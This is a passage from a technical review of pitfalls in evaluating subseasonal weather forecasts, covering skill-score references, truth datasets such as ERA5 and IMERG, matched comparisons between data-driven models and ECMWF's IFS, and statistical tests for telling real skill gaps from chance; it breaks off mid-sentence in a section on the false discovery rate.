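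A change in bias can also look like skill. In the later years, most of the models drifted warm as the forecast went on. They beat a simple regression at predicting the start of El Niño, a warming, but not the start of La Niña. When Risbey and colleagues swapped the two periods, the pattern reversed, though each period contained only a few such events.

These distortions grew with lead time and were small in the first month or two, so they should matter less for subseasonal forecasts. Even so, a hindcast test is slightly easier than live forecasting when each year's climatology comes partly from later years, as in the 2007–2011 test. A climatology from only the preceding years avoids this, if the model has hindcasts for them.

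### Pooling different climates

Suppose that more than 20 mm of rain falls in 80 percent of weeks at a wet station and 20 percent of weeks at a dry one. Every week, a forecaster issues each station's frequency as its forecast. The Brier score is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ at both stations.

When the stations are pooled, the event occurs half of the time, and a reference forecast of 50 percent has a Brier score of 0.25. The forecaster then appears to have a skill score of $1 - 0.16/0.25 = 0.36$, although the skill is zero when the reference is each station's own frequency.

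Pooling also makes real skill harder to see. Suppose a better forecaster can divide the weeks at each station into two equal groups, with true chances of 90 and 70 percent at the wet station and 30 and 10 percent at the dry one. The Brier score falls to 0.15. Skill measured against each station's own climatology rises from 0 to 0.06, but the pooled score rises from 0.36 to 0.40, which makes both forecasters look very good.

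Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, showed this with two imaginary islands where the weather was completely unpredictable. The more the islands' average temperatures differed, the more skill the standard scores gave to random draws from each island's climate. They also examined 25 winters of precipitation forecasts made one to two days ahead for the contiguous United States, using the equitable threat score, which measures how well forecasts pick out an event after allowing for lucky hits. For days with more than 5 mm, the score was about 0.42 when they pooled all locations and about 0.28 when they grouped locations by how often such days occur.

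Pooling seasons causes the same error. One remedy is to calculate the reference separately for each place and time of year. Another is to define the event by local quantiles, so that it is equally common everywhere. Most current subseasonal evaluations avoid the error because they use quintiles set for each place and date, but scores based on a fixed amount of rain or a fixed temperature can still suffer from it.

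A long record with a trend also combines different climates, which can make the correlation for the whole record higher than for either part. Fricker, Ferro and Stephenson (2013), in *Three recommendations for evaluating climate predictions*, give an example from forecasts of global temperature in the second year ahead. The correlation with observations was 0.43 for 1962–1981 and 0.75 for 1982–2002, but 0.76 for the whole period, because the whole period contains more of the warming. The whole-period value of an average error, such as the mean squared error, must lie between the values for the two parts. Fricker and colleagues warn that this may no longer hold if the error is divided by that of a climatology taken from the test period.

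### Averaging over places

Evaluators can combine places by adding up all the errors and then dividing, or by calculating a skill score for each place and averaging the results. The two methods can disagree about which model is better. In this example, one place has very variable weather and the other has steady weather:

| | Error, variable place | Error, steady place | Skill at each place | Skill from summed errors | Average of the two skill scores |
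|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology | 10.0 | 1.0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model A | 9.5 | 0.7 | 0.05 and 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Model B | 9.0 | 0.9 | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Summing the errors gives more weight to places where climatology has large errors. Averaging the skill scores treats all places equally, which Hamill and Juras think may be closer to what forecasters expect. However, a few extreme values can dominate the average. For quintile forecasts the choice usually matters little, because the expected RPS of climatology is about 0.8 almost everywhere. It matters more for squared error, the CRPS and rare events. Either method is acceptable if each place has many weeks of data, but an evaluator should choose one before seeing the results.

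Each grid cell also needs to be weighted by its area. On a regular latitude-longitude grid, a third of the cells lie within 30 degrees of the equator, but they cover half of the Earth's surface. If skill were 0.15 there and 0.02 elsewhere, the area-weighted average would be 0.085, while a simple average over cells would be 0.063.

The choice of region can favour one kind of model. ECMWF scores pressure everywhere, but temperature and precipitation only in grid cells with at least 50 percent land. Land-only scoring suits users, most of whom live on land, but it would have missed the data-driven models' weakest area in the Bureau of Meteorology's tests, which was temperature over the oceans.

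### Dry regions

Where it rarely rains, climatology's error is tiny, so small differences in error produce extreme skill scores. If climatology misses by an average of 0.2 mm a week and a model by 0.1 mm, the model has a skill score of 0.5, although no user would notice the improvement. If a tenth of the land had this score, it would add 0.05 to an average of local skill scores. Small differences can also lower the score. If heavy rain occurs in 1 percent of weeks and a model always gives it a 5 percent chance, the model's Brier skill score is about −0.16, even though its probability is only four percentage points too high.

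Quintiles do not solve this problem, and the false skill from dry weeks grows quickly as places get drier. Under the same counting rule, a forecaster who knows only how often it rains has an RPSS of 0.33 where half of the weeks are dry and 0.78 where 75 percent are. ECMWF's mask for arid places excludes neither kind of place. If such places made up 5 percent of the scored land and the forecaster had no skill elsewhere, the overall score would be about 0.035. *S2S-JEPA* leaves out places where the category boundaries are not distinct, which is safer. Another solution is to use the actual local frequency of each category as the reference.

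Hamill and Juras recommend running a climatological forecast through the whole scoring procedure to confirm that its skill is zero. This check would expose many of these errors. For temperature, the check is worth repeating with a climatology from the most recent ten years, to see how much skill the trend alone can produce.

### Percentage gains on small scores

Guan and colleagues write that their correction "doubles" the skill of AIFS-SUBS, from 0.03 to 0.06. This reduces the error by only about 3 percent. The same gain of 0.03 would raise the skill of a model that started at 0.10 by 30 percent.

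The effect is even stronger when the baseline is close to zero. For precipitation in weeks 5 and 6, S2S-JEPA scored 0.017 and the IFS 0.006, which is nearly three times the skill but a difference of only 0.011. The IFS's lead on temperature in week 3 was slightly larger, at 0.013, but that was only a 16 percent advantage.

Ratios of this kind are also unstable. S2S-JEPA would have had about one and a half times the IFS's precipitation skill if the IFS had scored 0.005 higher, and 17 times if it had scored 0.005 lower. If the baseline score is negative, the percentage gain is meaningless. A paper that reports a percentage gain should therefore also give both skill scores, the difference between them and the reference forecast used to calculate them.

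## Matching the truth data, starting data and forecast dates

A comparison can be unequal even when both models are evaluated with the same metric, correction and number of ensemble members. One model may have trained on the dataset used as truth, started from better data or forecast easier dates. Each of these differences can shift the result by about as much as the gaps evaluators report between models.

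### ERA5 as the truth

ECMWF produced ERA5 by running the 2016 version of the IFS on a grid of about 31 km and repeatedly correcting it towards observations. ERA5's surface pressure stays close to the real values because many instruments measure it. But according to *GPROF-IR* (2026), ECMWF feeds surface rainfall estimates into ERA5 only over parts of the contiguous United States. Elsewhere, the 2016 model's cloud and rain formulas calculate ERA5's rainfall from the corrected temperature, wind and humidity.

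Schmitt, Delorme and colleagues (2026), in *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model*, collect evidence of the resulting errors. In the tropics, ERA5 has rain about twice as often as several satellite products, and at the wrong time of day. It also has 25 to 34 percent too little rain from the large storm clusters that supply more than half of the tropical total. *MSWEP V3* (2026) scores rainfall products against rain gauges, with higher scores being better. In the tropics, ERA5 scored 0.26 and IMERG, NASA's satellite-based product, scored 0.37. ERA5 did better in cold climates, scoring 0.68 to IMERG's 0.63.

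Errors in the amount of rain matter less for quintile forecasts. If ERA5 has 20 percent too little rain at some place every week, it still puts the right weeks in the wettest fifth. Errors that put the wrong weeks there do more harm, but if they are unrelated to the forecasts, they lower every model's skill in the same proportion. For example, if ERA5's weekly anomalies have a correlation of 0.8 with the real ones, two models with true skills of 0.10 and 0.08, measured by squared error, would appear to have skills of 0.064 and 0.051, a smaller gap but in the same order.

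Some of ERA5's errors are predictable, however, and a network trained on ERA5 can learn them. If the old formulas produce too much rain whenever tropical air is moist, the network will too. Suppose the predictable part of real rainfall accounts for 5 percent of the variance, and the predictable part of ERA5's error for another 1 percent. One model has learned both parts and the other only the first:

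| Model | Skill scored on ERA5 | Skill scored on real rainfall |
|---|---|---|
| Has learned real rainfall and ERA5's errors | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Has learned real rainfall only | 0.05 | 0.05 |

ERA5 was produced with a 2016 version of the IFS, so the current IFS may share some of ERA5's errors. But ECMWF has since changed the model's rain formulas, so using ERA5 as the truth should favour data-driven models trained on it, mainly for rainfall and most of all in the tropics.

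### Scoring rainfall forecasts on other records

A model has an advantage when it is scored against the data it was trained on. The clearest evidence comes from forecasts of up to 15 days. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that produces two rainfall forecasts from one network, one trained on IMERG and the other on PARDIG, an experimental estimate based on radar in space. The IMERG output had the lower error when IMERG was the truth. It did worse than the PARDIG output against ground radar in the United States, and about equally well against 24-hour rain gauge totals. Both outputs used the same network and starting data, so the difference in training target is the likely cause.

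The choice of truth data also changed the size of PARDIG's advantage over other models. At short lead times, its output reduced the CRPS by up to 60 percent when scored against IMERG, 30 percent against radar and 10 percent against gauges. Since these scores use raw rain amounts, debiasing would probably remove part of each gain.

Schmitt and colleagues created Laxmi by retraining AIFS-CRPS with IMERG rainfall in place of ERA5 rainfall. Measured against IMERG, Laxmi's CRPS for daily rain was 19.3 percent lower than that of AIFS-CRPS at a lead time of one day and 3.4 percent lower at ten days. Some of this gain is probably real, because IMERG matches radar and gauges better than ERA5 does in many regions. But we can't tell from a test against IMERG how much of the gain comes from better forecasts and how much from a closer match to IMERG.

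Data-driven models can beat a physics-based model even when the truth data come from a source they were not trained on. Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026), in *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*, tested three Google DeepMind models trained on ECMWF's data. They compared the models' forecasts over Africa with three products that blend satellite and gauge data, after correcting every model's forecasts, including the IFS's, towards each product with the same statistical method. The data-driven models' median improvement over the IFS was about 5 percent across products and seasons. The data-driven models did better in wet regions, and the IFS did better in dry highlands. However, some of the test years overlap with the data-driven models' training.

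There is much less evidence for weeks 3 to 6. In *SimCast-S2S*, Dang and Mamalakis (2026) trained a rainfall model for weeks 3 and 4 on climate simulations, refined it on ERA5, and tested it on ERA5 for 2021 to 2025. Its mean absolute error was 1.32 hundredths of a standard deviation before the refinement, the same as that of ECMWF's model, and 1.30 after it. The whole lead therefore came from the refinement, in which the network may have learned more about real rainfall or only about ERA5's version of it. Scoring both models on IMERG would help to show which.

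ECMWF makes this kind of check in its real-time competition by also comparing forecasts with IMERG and MSWEP, without letting the results affect the ranking. MSWEP is only a partial check because it blends gauge and satellite data with ERA5. *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (2024) notes that IMERG's calibration can give too little light rain and too much heavy rain. It also notes that rainfall products agree better when averaged over larger areas and longer periods, which helps with weekly totals on a coarse grid. The evaluator should calculate category boundaries separately for each product, so that a constant difference in amount does not count as forecast error.

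The usual argument for using a single truth dataset is stronger for temperature and pressure. As *Verification Data and the Skill of Decadal Predictions*, by Boer, Sospedra-Alfonso and colleagues, summarizes it, forecast errors soon become much larger than the uncertainty in the observations. A second dataset is still an easy check. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) repeats some of its tests with operational IFS analyses as the truth, because ERA5 might favour models trained on it. Any advantage from that choice goes to the IFS, so a data-driven model that beats the IFS against both datasets has a stronger case.

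### Starting a model from unfamiliar data

Even the preliminary version of ERA5 is released about five days late, so live forecasts normally start from an operational analysis. ECMWF's current analysis uses IFS version 50r1 on a grid of about 9 km. It updates the ocean and sea ice together with the atmosphere, whereas ERA5 takes sea surface temperature and sea ice from outside sources. A network tuned on one analysis can respond to systematic differences in the other as if they were real weather signals.

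Developers usually deal with this by training the model further on the analysis they will use. In *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis*, Subich (2024) adapted GraphCast to Canada's analysis with about two years of data. Schloer and colleagues refined one version of their subseasonal model, AIFS-SUBS, partly on operational analyses and another, AIFS-SUBS-ERA5, on ERA5 alone.

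Schloer and colleagues entered AIFS-SUBS-ERA5 in the live competition and later ran AIFS-SUBS for the same weeks, starting it from ERA5. AIFS-SUBS scored slightly lower, which they attribute to the unfamiliar starting data. They report the same effect in AIFS-ENS-v2, ECMWF's medium-range ensemble. But that model's finer grid and shorter time step also caused strong biases, so we can't tell from its score how much the starting data mattered.

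The comparison between the two subseasonal versions has fewer confounding differences, because they share an architecture and the first stage of training. But the second stage could also have changed AIFS-SUBS in other ways. A full test would start both versions from both kinds of analysis. Schloer and colleagues could not do this with the current analysis, because version 50r1 became available only in May 2026, after the test weeks.

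A mismatch of this kind should put the data-driven model at a disadvantage. Schloer and colleagues therefore expect the 2007–2011 hindcasts, which also started from ERA5, to understate how well AIFS-SUBS will perform in real time. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology's tests may have had the same problem, because de Burgh-Day and colleagues started the operational version of GraphCast from ERA5, although its developers had fine-tuned it on IFS data. The opposite error is to test a model from ERA5 and assume that it will perform as well from an operational analysis it was not trained on.

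### Later observations and late data

An ERA5 state for 00 UTC includes observations from the next nine hours, while ECMWF's operational analysis for the same time includes only the next three. ERA5 processes observations in 12-hour blocks, from 09 to 21 UTC and from 21 to 09 UTC, and *HealDA* (2026) points out that every state in a block draws on observations up to the block's end. *GraphCast* (2022) removed ERA5's advantage by starting its forecasts at 06 and 18 UTC, when both analyses include observations from the next three hours.

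Six extra hours of observations give a forecast only a tiny advantage at subseasonal range. In tests by Guan and colleagues, the debiased IFS lost about 0.03 of its temperature skill between week 3 and week 4, or roughly 0.004 a day, so six hours would be worth about 0.001. *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (2024) also describes the effect as small, particularly at long lead times.

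Late data matter more, because at the same rate a forecast that must start from data five days old loses about 0.02, as much as many systems differ by. The competition avoids this loss by letting teams use any data stamped before Thursday 00 UTC, whenever they arrive, and giving them four days to submit (ECMWF, *Suitable initialisation data*). This suits a comparison of models because everyone is limited to information about the same period. But someone who needs a forecast on Thursday cannot use one that depends on data arriving on Saturday. Claims about a forecasting service should therefore use lead times counted from when the forecast reaches its users.

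### Dates, lead times and grids

Both models should forecast the same weeks from the same start dates, because some periods are much easier to predict than others. The published comparison between FuXi-S2S and ECMWF's model did not fully meet this condition. Gaps in archives often prevent a full match. Nath and colleagues had no IFS ensemble forecasts for 2023 and no forecasts from FGN, a data-driven model, before 2022, so a direct comparison of the two can use only 2022, 2024 and 2025.

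A data-driven model can start on any day, but ECMWF now runs hindcasts only for odd days of the month. If an evaluator pairs each data-driven forecast with an IFS hindcast started two days earlier, the IFS's temperature skill drops by about 0.009. Ensembles that combine several start dates create a similar problem. In one of its analyses of dynamical models, ECMWF built the Japanese ensemble for each Thursday from five members started that day and five from each of the two days before. ECMWF's *Verification methodology* warns that if centres combine start dates in live forecasts but not in the hindcast test, the test understates their skill.

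Lead times also need an exact definition. Schloer and colleagues define weeks 2 to 6 as roughly days 8 to 42, which makes week 3 days 15 to 21. In the competition, the first target week covers days 19 to 25 and is also called week 3. The four-day difference changes temperature skill by about 0.017, so comparing "week 3" scores across papers requires checking which days they cover.

The forecast and the truth data can also use different weekly averages. The competition calculates the true weekly temperature from four values a day, while AIFS-SUBS predicts the temperature at only one time of day. Measuring the model's forecasts against its own climatology removes the constant part of this difference, but the remaining noise worsens its score.

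The evaluator should put all forecasts and observations on the same grid before calculating categories or scores. Otherwise a model with a fine grid can score worse for small-scale detail that the truth dataset does not contain. For rain, the regridding method should preserve the total amount, as Masiwal and colleagues did when they moved forecasts and Indian observations to a common 4° grid.

### Which version of the IFS

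Hindcasts and live forecasts test the IFS under different conditions. Hindcasts have fewer ensemble members, and each set comes from a single model version and takes its atmospheric starting state from ERA5. Live forecasts start from the operational analysis, and an archive of them mixes versions as ECMWF upgrades the model. For example, ECMWF's analysis of forecasts from July 2024 to June 2025 combines versions 48r1 and 49r1. Nath and colleagues warn that the IFS is "not a stationary benchmark" and advise future studies to name the version.

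If upgrades improve the IFS, an archive of its forecasts reaching back several years understates the current version's skill and favours the data-driven model. Even a recent benchmark soon goes out of date. Schloer and colleagues found a near-tie between AIFS-SUBS and IFS version 49r1, but ECMWF replaced 49r1 with 50r1 on 12 May 2026, so the result may not hold for the newer version.

### A matched comparison for rainfall in one week

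Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether AIFS-SUBS-ERA5 predicts rainfall over land for days 19 to 25 better than IFS version 49r1. The hindcasts for 2007 to 2011 allow a closely matched test:

| Condition | Choice |
|---|---|
| Start dates | 00 UTC on the 1st, 7th, 13th, 19th and 25th of each month, leaving out the last three dates of 2011 because their target weeks run into the training years; 297 starts |
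| Target | Total rainfall over days 19 to 25, with the start date as day 1 |
| Starting data | ERA5 for the atmosphere in both models |
| Members | Ten from each model |
| Grid and area | 1.5° grid, preserving total rainfall; land between 60°S and 60°N, without very dry places |
| Anomalies | Each member measured against the same member in the other four years, then divided by that model's usual variability for the place and season |
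| Truth | ERA5 and IMERG, scored separately, with anomalies calculated in the same way; rain gauges where there are enough |
| Score | Fair CRPS, with errors summed over places and dates before dividing |
| Reference | Climatology from the other four years, to check that the better model has any skill |
| Results to keep | Both models' errors for every start date, so that a paired test for chance is possible |

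AIFS-SUBS-ERA5 is the right version here because its developers refined it on the same kind of data it starts from. The latitudes are limited because IMERG is less reliable over frozen ground. Dividing by each model's variability keeps a model from gaining an advantage on one of the records just because its rain is generally heavier or lighter.

If AIFS-SUBS-ERA5 scored better than IFS 49r1 against both ERA5 and IMERG, by more than chance could explain, the evaluator could say that it predicted that week's rainfall better in 2007 to 2011. If it scored better only against ERA5, the evaluator could say only that it was better at predicting ERA5's rainfall. Comparing today's live services would need a separate test with IFS 50r1, full-size ensembles and operational starting data.

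## Telling a real gap from chance

Suppose a well-matched one-year test gives an RPSS of 0.10 for model A and 0.08 for model B. Model A may be better, or its lead may be due to that year's weather. To decide, an evaluator has to estimate how much the gap would vary from year to year if both models stayed the same.

### Few independent cases in a large dataset

A year of daily forecasts on a 1.5° global grid contains more than ten million pairs of forecast and outcome. These pairs are far from independent, so they provide much less evidence than ten million independent pairs, which would be enough to settle almost any comparison.

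Weekly averages that begin a day apart share six of their seven days. If each week's score is roughly the average of seven independent daily contributions, 365 daily starts contain only as much information as 52 separate weeks. The 939 Monday and Friday weeks that Guan and colleagues tested cover only about 470 separate weeks.

Separate weeks can also resemble each other. Suppose that A's lead over B in one week has a correlation of $\rho$ with its lead the week before, and that this correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further week. Then $n$ weeks are worth about

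$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.3$, a year of 52 weeks is worth 28.

Even this number can overstate the evidence when a rare event decides the result. A season has 13 weeks, and one MJO episode can fill four of them. If A leads B by 0.05 during the episode and ties with it in the other nine weeks, A finishes the season 0.015 ahead. The whole lead comes from one episode, so it counts as one example of A forecasting better, however many weeks and grid cells the episode covers.

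Neighbouring places share their weather too. If the score differences at $m$ places vary equally and have an average correlation of $\bar r$ with each other, their mean is as precise as one from

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\,\bar r}$$

independent places. A 1.5° grid has about 29,000 points. With an average correlation of only 0.01, they are worth about 100 independent points, and a finer grid would add almost nothing.

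The evaluator can avoid estimating this number by combining all places into one score per week and measuring how much that score varies between weeks, because this variation already includes the effect of weather that places share.

### Comparing the models in pairs

Some weeks are easy for every model and others are hard for every model. If both models forecast the same weeks, much of this variation cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. For two models whose weekly scores have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho_{AB}$, the standard deviation of the difference is

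$$\sigma_d = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho_{AB})}$$

Suppose that weekly RPSS has a standard deviation of 0.10 for both models and a correlation of 0.875 between them. The difference then has a standard deviation of 0.05. For 52 independent weeks, the 95 percent confidence intervals are:

| Quantity | Average | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.073 to 0.127 |
| Model B | 0.08 | 0.053 to 0.107 |
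| A minus B, week by week | 0.02 | 0.006 to 0.034 |

The separate intervals overlap widely, but the interval for the difference excludes zero. A gap of 0.014 is enough for that, whereas the separate intervals would overlap until the gap reached 0.054. Jolliffe and Ebert give a real example in *How do I know whether one forecast system performs significantly better than another?*, using 59 days of temperature forecasts. The two models had average errors of 3.8 and 2.9 °C. Their intervals overlapped, but the interval for the difference was 0.9 ± 0.77 °C, which excludes zero.

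The same mistake occurs in formal tests. DelSole and Tippett (2016), in *Forecast Comparison Based on Random Walks*, warn that standard tests for correlation and mean squared error assume independent samples. Two models tested over the same period violate this assumption because they are scored against the same observations and tend to fail on the same dates. Their earlier paper, *Comparing Forecast Skill* (2014), showed that the error biases these tests towards finding no difference, so forecasting centres may have overlooked real improvements.

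*Detecting Improvements in Forecast Correlation Skill* (Siegert, Bellprat and colleagues, 2017) compared two versions of a seasonal model over 17 summers, one starting from average soil and snow conditions and the other from the actual conditions. For temperature in western Africa, using the actual conditions raised the correlation with observations from 0.69 to 0.75. The two sets of forecasts had a correlation of 0.98 with each other.

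A test that treated the two correlations as independent gave a p-value of 0.37, meaning that chance would produce an improvement at least this large 37 percent of the time if the versions were equally good. A test that allowed for the link between the forecasts gave 0.026. Siegert and colleagues simulated 100,000 sets of 17 summers in which the improvement was real. The second test detected it in 54 percent of the sets, compared with none for the first. They caution that an improvement this small may be statistically significant without mattering much in practice.

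### The paired block bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates sampling error by drawing new samples from the test data. The paired block version keeps both models' forecasts for each date together and draws several consecutive weeks at a time:

1. For each week, add up the errors of model A, model B and climatology over all places.
2. Divide the record into blocks long enough to contain most of the dependence between weeks, perhaps six to eight weeks if MJO episodes matter.
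3. Draw blocks at random, allowing repeats, until the new sample is as long as the original. Use the same blocks for both models and for climatology.
4. Calculate both skill scores from the summed errors and subtract one from the other.
5. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the differences is the confidence interval.

This method tests the gap in average skill, which evaluators usually report, and it does not require normally distributed errors. It does assume that the blocks are nearly independent and that the test period is a fair sample of future weather. If the test period has no El Niño, for example, the redrawn samples will not have one either.

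The number of blocks is usually the main limitation. Half a year contains only four blocks of six weeks, and the five-year AIFS-SUBS test has five blocks if the evaluator redraws whole years. Gilleland, Hering and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the Tests*, found that bootstraps of this kind handle dependence over time and between models well, but need large samples to be accurate. The most robust method they compared was the Hering-Genton test, which tests the average paired difference and fits a curve to the correlation between successive differences.

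### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

The Wilcoxon test uses the order of the weekly differences instead of their exact sizes. Suppose A's lead over B in six weeks is +0.06, −0.01, +0.03, +0.02, −0.04 and +0.05. The evaluator ranks these from smallest to largest, ignoring the signs. The ranks of A's two losses, 1 and 4, add up to 5, and the ranks of its four wins add up to 16.

If the models were equally good, each rank would be equally likely to be a win or a loss, which gives 64 possible patterns. In 10 of them, the ranks of the losses add up to 5 or less. Another 10 are equally extreme in B's favour, so the p-value is 20/64, or 0.31, and A's lead could easily be chance.

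A few extreme weeks affect this test less than they affect an average. The test assumes that the weeks are independent and that, if the two models were equally skilful, the differences between their weekly scores would be spread symmetrically around zero. If one model's advantage persists from week to week, the p-values will be too small. Talib and colleagues use this test to compare weekly scores in ECMWF's competition.

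### The random-walk test

DelSole and Tippett's test uses only which model did better each time. A count starts at zero, goes up by one when A has the better score and down by one when B does. If the models are equally good and the weeks are independent, the count behaves like repeated tosses of a fair coin. After $N$ weeks, it lies between about $-2\sqrt{N}$ and $+2\sqrt{N}$ 95 percent of the time. A model therefore has to win the following number of weeks to show a significant lead:

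| Weeks compared | Wins needed | Share of weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 11 | 85% |
| 26 | 19 | 73% |
| 52 | 34 | 65% |
| 104 | 63 | 61% |

The test works with any score that can rank two forecasts of a single event, and it assumes nothing about the distribution of errors. A plot of the count also shows when one model gained its lead. DelSole and Tippett tested seasonal forecasts of Pacific sea temperature and found that the count for a US model, CFSv2, changed direction around 2000. In late 1998, the system that produced the model's starting states had begun using new satellite data.

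The random-walk test ignores the size of each win. Suppose A is better by 0.01 in 16 weeks and worse by 0.06 in four. A is significantly better by the random-walk test (p = 0.01), but B has the higher average score. The Wilcoxon test also favours A, but not significantly. Someone interested in average skill should use the bootstrap here, while someone who wants the model that is more often right could prefer the random-walk test.

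Dependence between weeks is also a problem because a persistent lead too easily pushes the count of wins outside the test's limits. DelSole and Tippett tried several corrections and found that the conclusions depended on which one they used. They recommend applying the test unchanged and stating that it tests for independent, evenly matched contests. They argue that a significant result is useful even if persistence caused it, because the model that did better recently will probably do better next time. That is a good reason to give the model more weight in the next forecast, but only weak evidence that it is better in general, since one long episode could have produced the lead.

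In *Recent Developments in Forecast Quality Assessment*, DelSole (2018) tested forecasts averaged over weeks 3 and 4 for the contiguous United States, with weekly starts from 1999 to 2015, and found that the dynamical models beat persistence. Each two-week target shares a week with the next one, so successive comparisons were not independent. In most cases the models beat persistence often enough that this did not matter, but it could decide a closer comparison between two models.

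### How many weeks a gap of 0.01 requires

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. If the average weekly gap is $\delta$ and the paired differences have a standard deviation of $\sigma_d$, a test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma_d}{\delta}\right)^2$$

independent weeks. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 sets the power. With a standard deviation of 0.05 and a true gap of 0.01, the result is $(2.8 \times 5)^2 = 196$ weeks, or nearly four years. These inputs are illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on them:

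| True gap in RPSS | $\sigma_d = 0.03$ | $\sigma_d = 0.05$ | $\sigma_d = 0.08$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 282 weeks | 784 weeks | 2,007 weeks |
| 0.01 | 71 weeks | 196 weeks | 502 weeks |
| 0.02 | 18 weeks | 49 weeks | 125 weeks |

If successive differences have a correlation of 0.3, the required sample rises from 196 weeks to 364, or seven years. With independent weeks, the random-walk test would need about 310 because it ignores the size of each win, while the Wilcoxon test would need about 205.

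Apparently nobody has published a measured value of $\sigma_d$ for subseasonal RPSS, but it could be calculated from existing data. ECMWF's open archive contains the forecasts that teams submitted to its competition, sorted by team and start date. An evaluator could score these and the IFS forecasts for the same weeks, then calculate the standard deviation and week-to-week correlation of the score differences. With 26 weeks, the estimate of $\sigma_d$ would have a standard error of about 14 percent, so the required number of weeks would be uncertain by nearly 30 percent.

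With the illustrative values, a 26-week test has only a 17 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 0.01. The measured gap would have to reach 0.019 to be significant, so any significant lead in such a short test will be at least about twice the true gap.

A non-significant difference does not show that two models are equally good. DelSole and Tippett found no significant difference between a NASA model and either of two others, although one of those two was significantly better than the other. A claim that a new model "matches" the IFS needs a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude any gap that would matter. With the same standard deviation, showing that two equally good models are within 0.01 of each other takes about 214 weeks.

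### Sampling error that more members cannot remove

Larger ensembles do not solve this problem. For $N$ independent start dates and $M$ members, the variance of the average score difference is roughly

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{weather}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{members}}}{M}\right)$$

More members reduce only the second term. The first comes from having a single real outcome for each date.

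The apparent rise in North Atlantic Oscillation skill between days 20 and 30 came from an IFS ensemble with 100 members but only 80 start dates. To see how much the correlation could vary by chance, Roberts and Vitart treated each member in turn as the truth and correlated it with the mean of the others. At every lead time, the correlation with the real outcomes fell within the range of these correlations, so chance could explain its rises and falls in a sample of 80 dates.

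Roberts and Vitart found that at many lead times beyond three weeks, the measured correlation, spread, error and variability were inconsistent with one another, so they could not all have been correct. A larger ensemble would not have fixed this. They also simulated a perfectly reliable 100-member ensemble with a true correlation of 0.2. In 30 to 35 percent of trials with 30 start dates, the ensemble mean appeared to predict reality at least 1.5 times as well as it predicted the ensemble's own members. With 300 dates, this happened in about 5 percent of trials. Bootstrap intervals for this ratio gave too many false alarms, especially with fewer than 50 dates.

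Evaluators could use the same approach to compare two models. They would replace the real weather with one member of an ensemble, score both models against it, and repeat this with other members. The variation in the gap between the models' scores would show how much the gap depends on which possible outcome occurred.

### Two decades of physics-based forecasts

Improvements are hard to prove for physics-based models too. *Evaluating seasonal forecast improvements over the past two decades* (O'Reilly, Macleod and colleagues, 2026) compared successive seasonal forecasting systems from three major centres. More than 20 years of issued forecasts were too few to support firm conclusions, so the study relied mainly on hindcasts. It also allowed for differences in ensemble size and period.

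The hindcasts showed significant improvements in the tropics in both winter and summer. Outside the tropics, strong improvements appeared only in winter over the North Pacific and North America, where better forecasts of tropical sea temperature helped. Improvements were patchy or absent over Eurasia and much of the rest of the extratropics, though real gains there may have been too small to detect.

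Seasonal forecasting is an extreme case because each year provides only one winter. Siegert and colleagues estimate that it would take 120 winters to detect, with 80 percent power, a rise in correlation from 0.1 to 0.4 for the winter North Atlantic Oscillation. Subseasonal forecasters get more cases each year but often look for much smaller improvements.

The choice of period also matters. Weisheimer, Befort and colleagues (2020) found in *Seasonal Forecasts of the Twentieth Century* that one forecasting system had less skill in the middle of the century than in the early decades. A confidence interval computed from 20 recent years does not account for such changes. In DelSole and Tippett's comparison, the US model CCSM4 ranked last over 1999–2014, but over 2011–2014 alone, with a more recent bias correction, it significantly outperformed a Canadian model from the top group.

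### Many variables, regions and seasons

A test at the 5 percent level gives a false positive in one of every 20 comparisons between equally good models, on average. With three variables and two lead times, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^6$, or 26 percent, if the tests are independent. Repeating the six tests in each of four seasons raises that chance to 71 percent.

The simplest correction divides the 5 percent significance threshold by the number of tests, so with six tests, each needs a p-value of 0.0083 or lower. In the power example, this raises the number of weeks needed from 196 to about 300. An evaluator who names one main comparison in advance, such as week-3 rainfall over land, does not need the extra weeks and can treat the other results as exploratory.

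Related tests give fewer independent confirmations than they seem to. In ECMWF's competition, one Thursday's forecast for days 26 to 32 covers the same week as the next Thursday's forecast for days 19 to 25. A model that leads at both lead times over a season has therefore been tested twice on almost exactly the same weather.

Maps make the problem much worse because they can contain thousands of tests. Wilks (2016), in *The Stippling Shows Statistically Significant Gridpoints*, criticizes the usual practice of testing each grid point alone and marking every one that appears significant. Neighboring points share the same weather, so false positives cluster into patches that look physically meaningful, and researchers then invent explanations for them. The practice remains common. Schutte, Olivetti and colleagues (2026), in *The Stippled Gridpoints are Statistically Significant*, sampled 50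 climate and weather papers and found that only one of the 18 that tested significance on a map corrected for multiple tests.

The count of significant points can be misleading, as Siegert and colleagues' seasonal comparison shows. The improvement was significant at 443 of 6,964 land points, or 6.4 percent, when chance alone would produce 5 percent. If the points were independent, the probability of so many being significant by chance would be about two in ten million. But Siegert and colleagues estimated from the size of the patches on the map that the points were equivalent to only about 90 independent ones, and with so few, 6.4 percent would not be unusual.

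Wilks recommends controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the points marked as significant. The evaluator sorts the $N$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest one that satisfies

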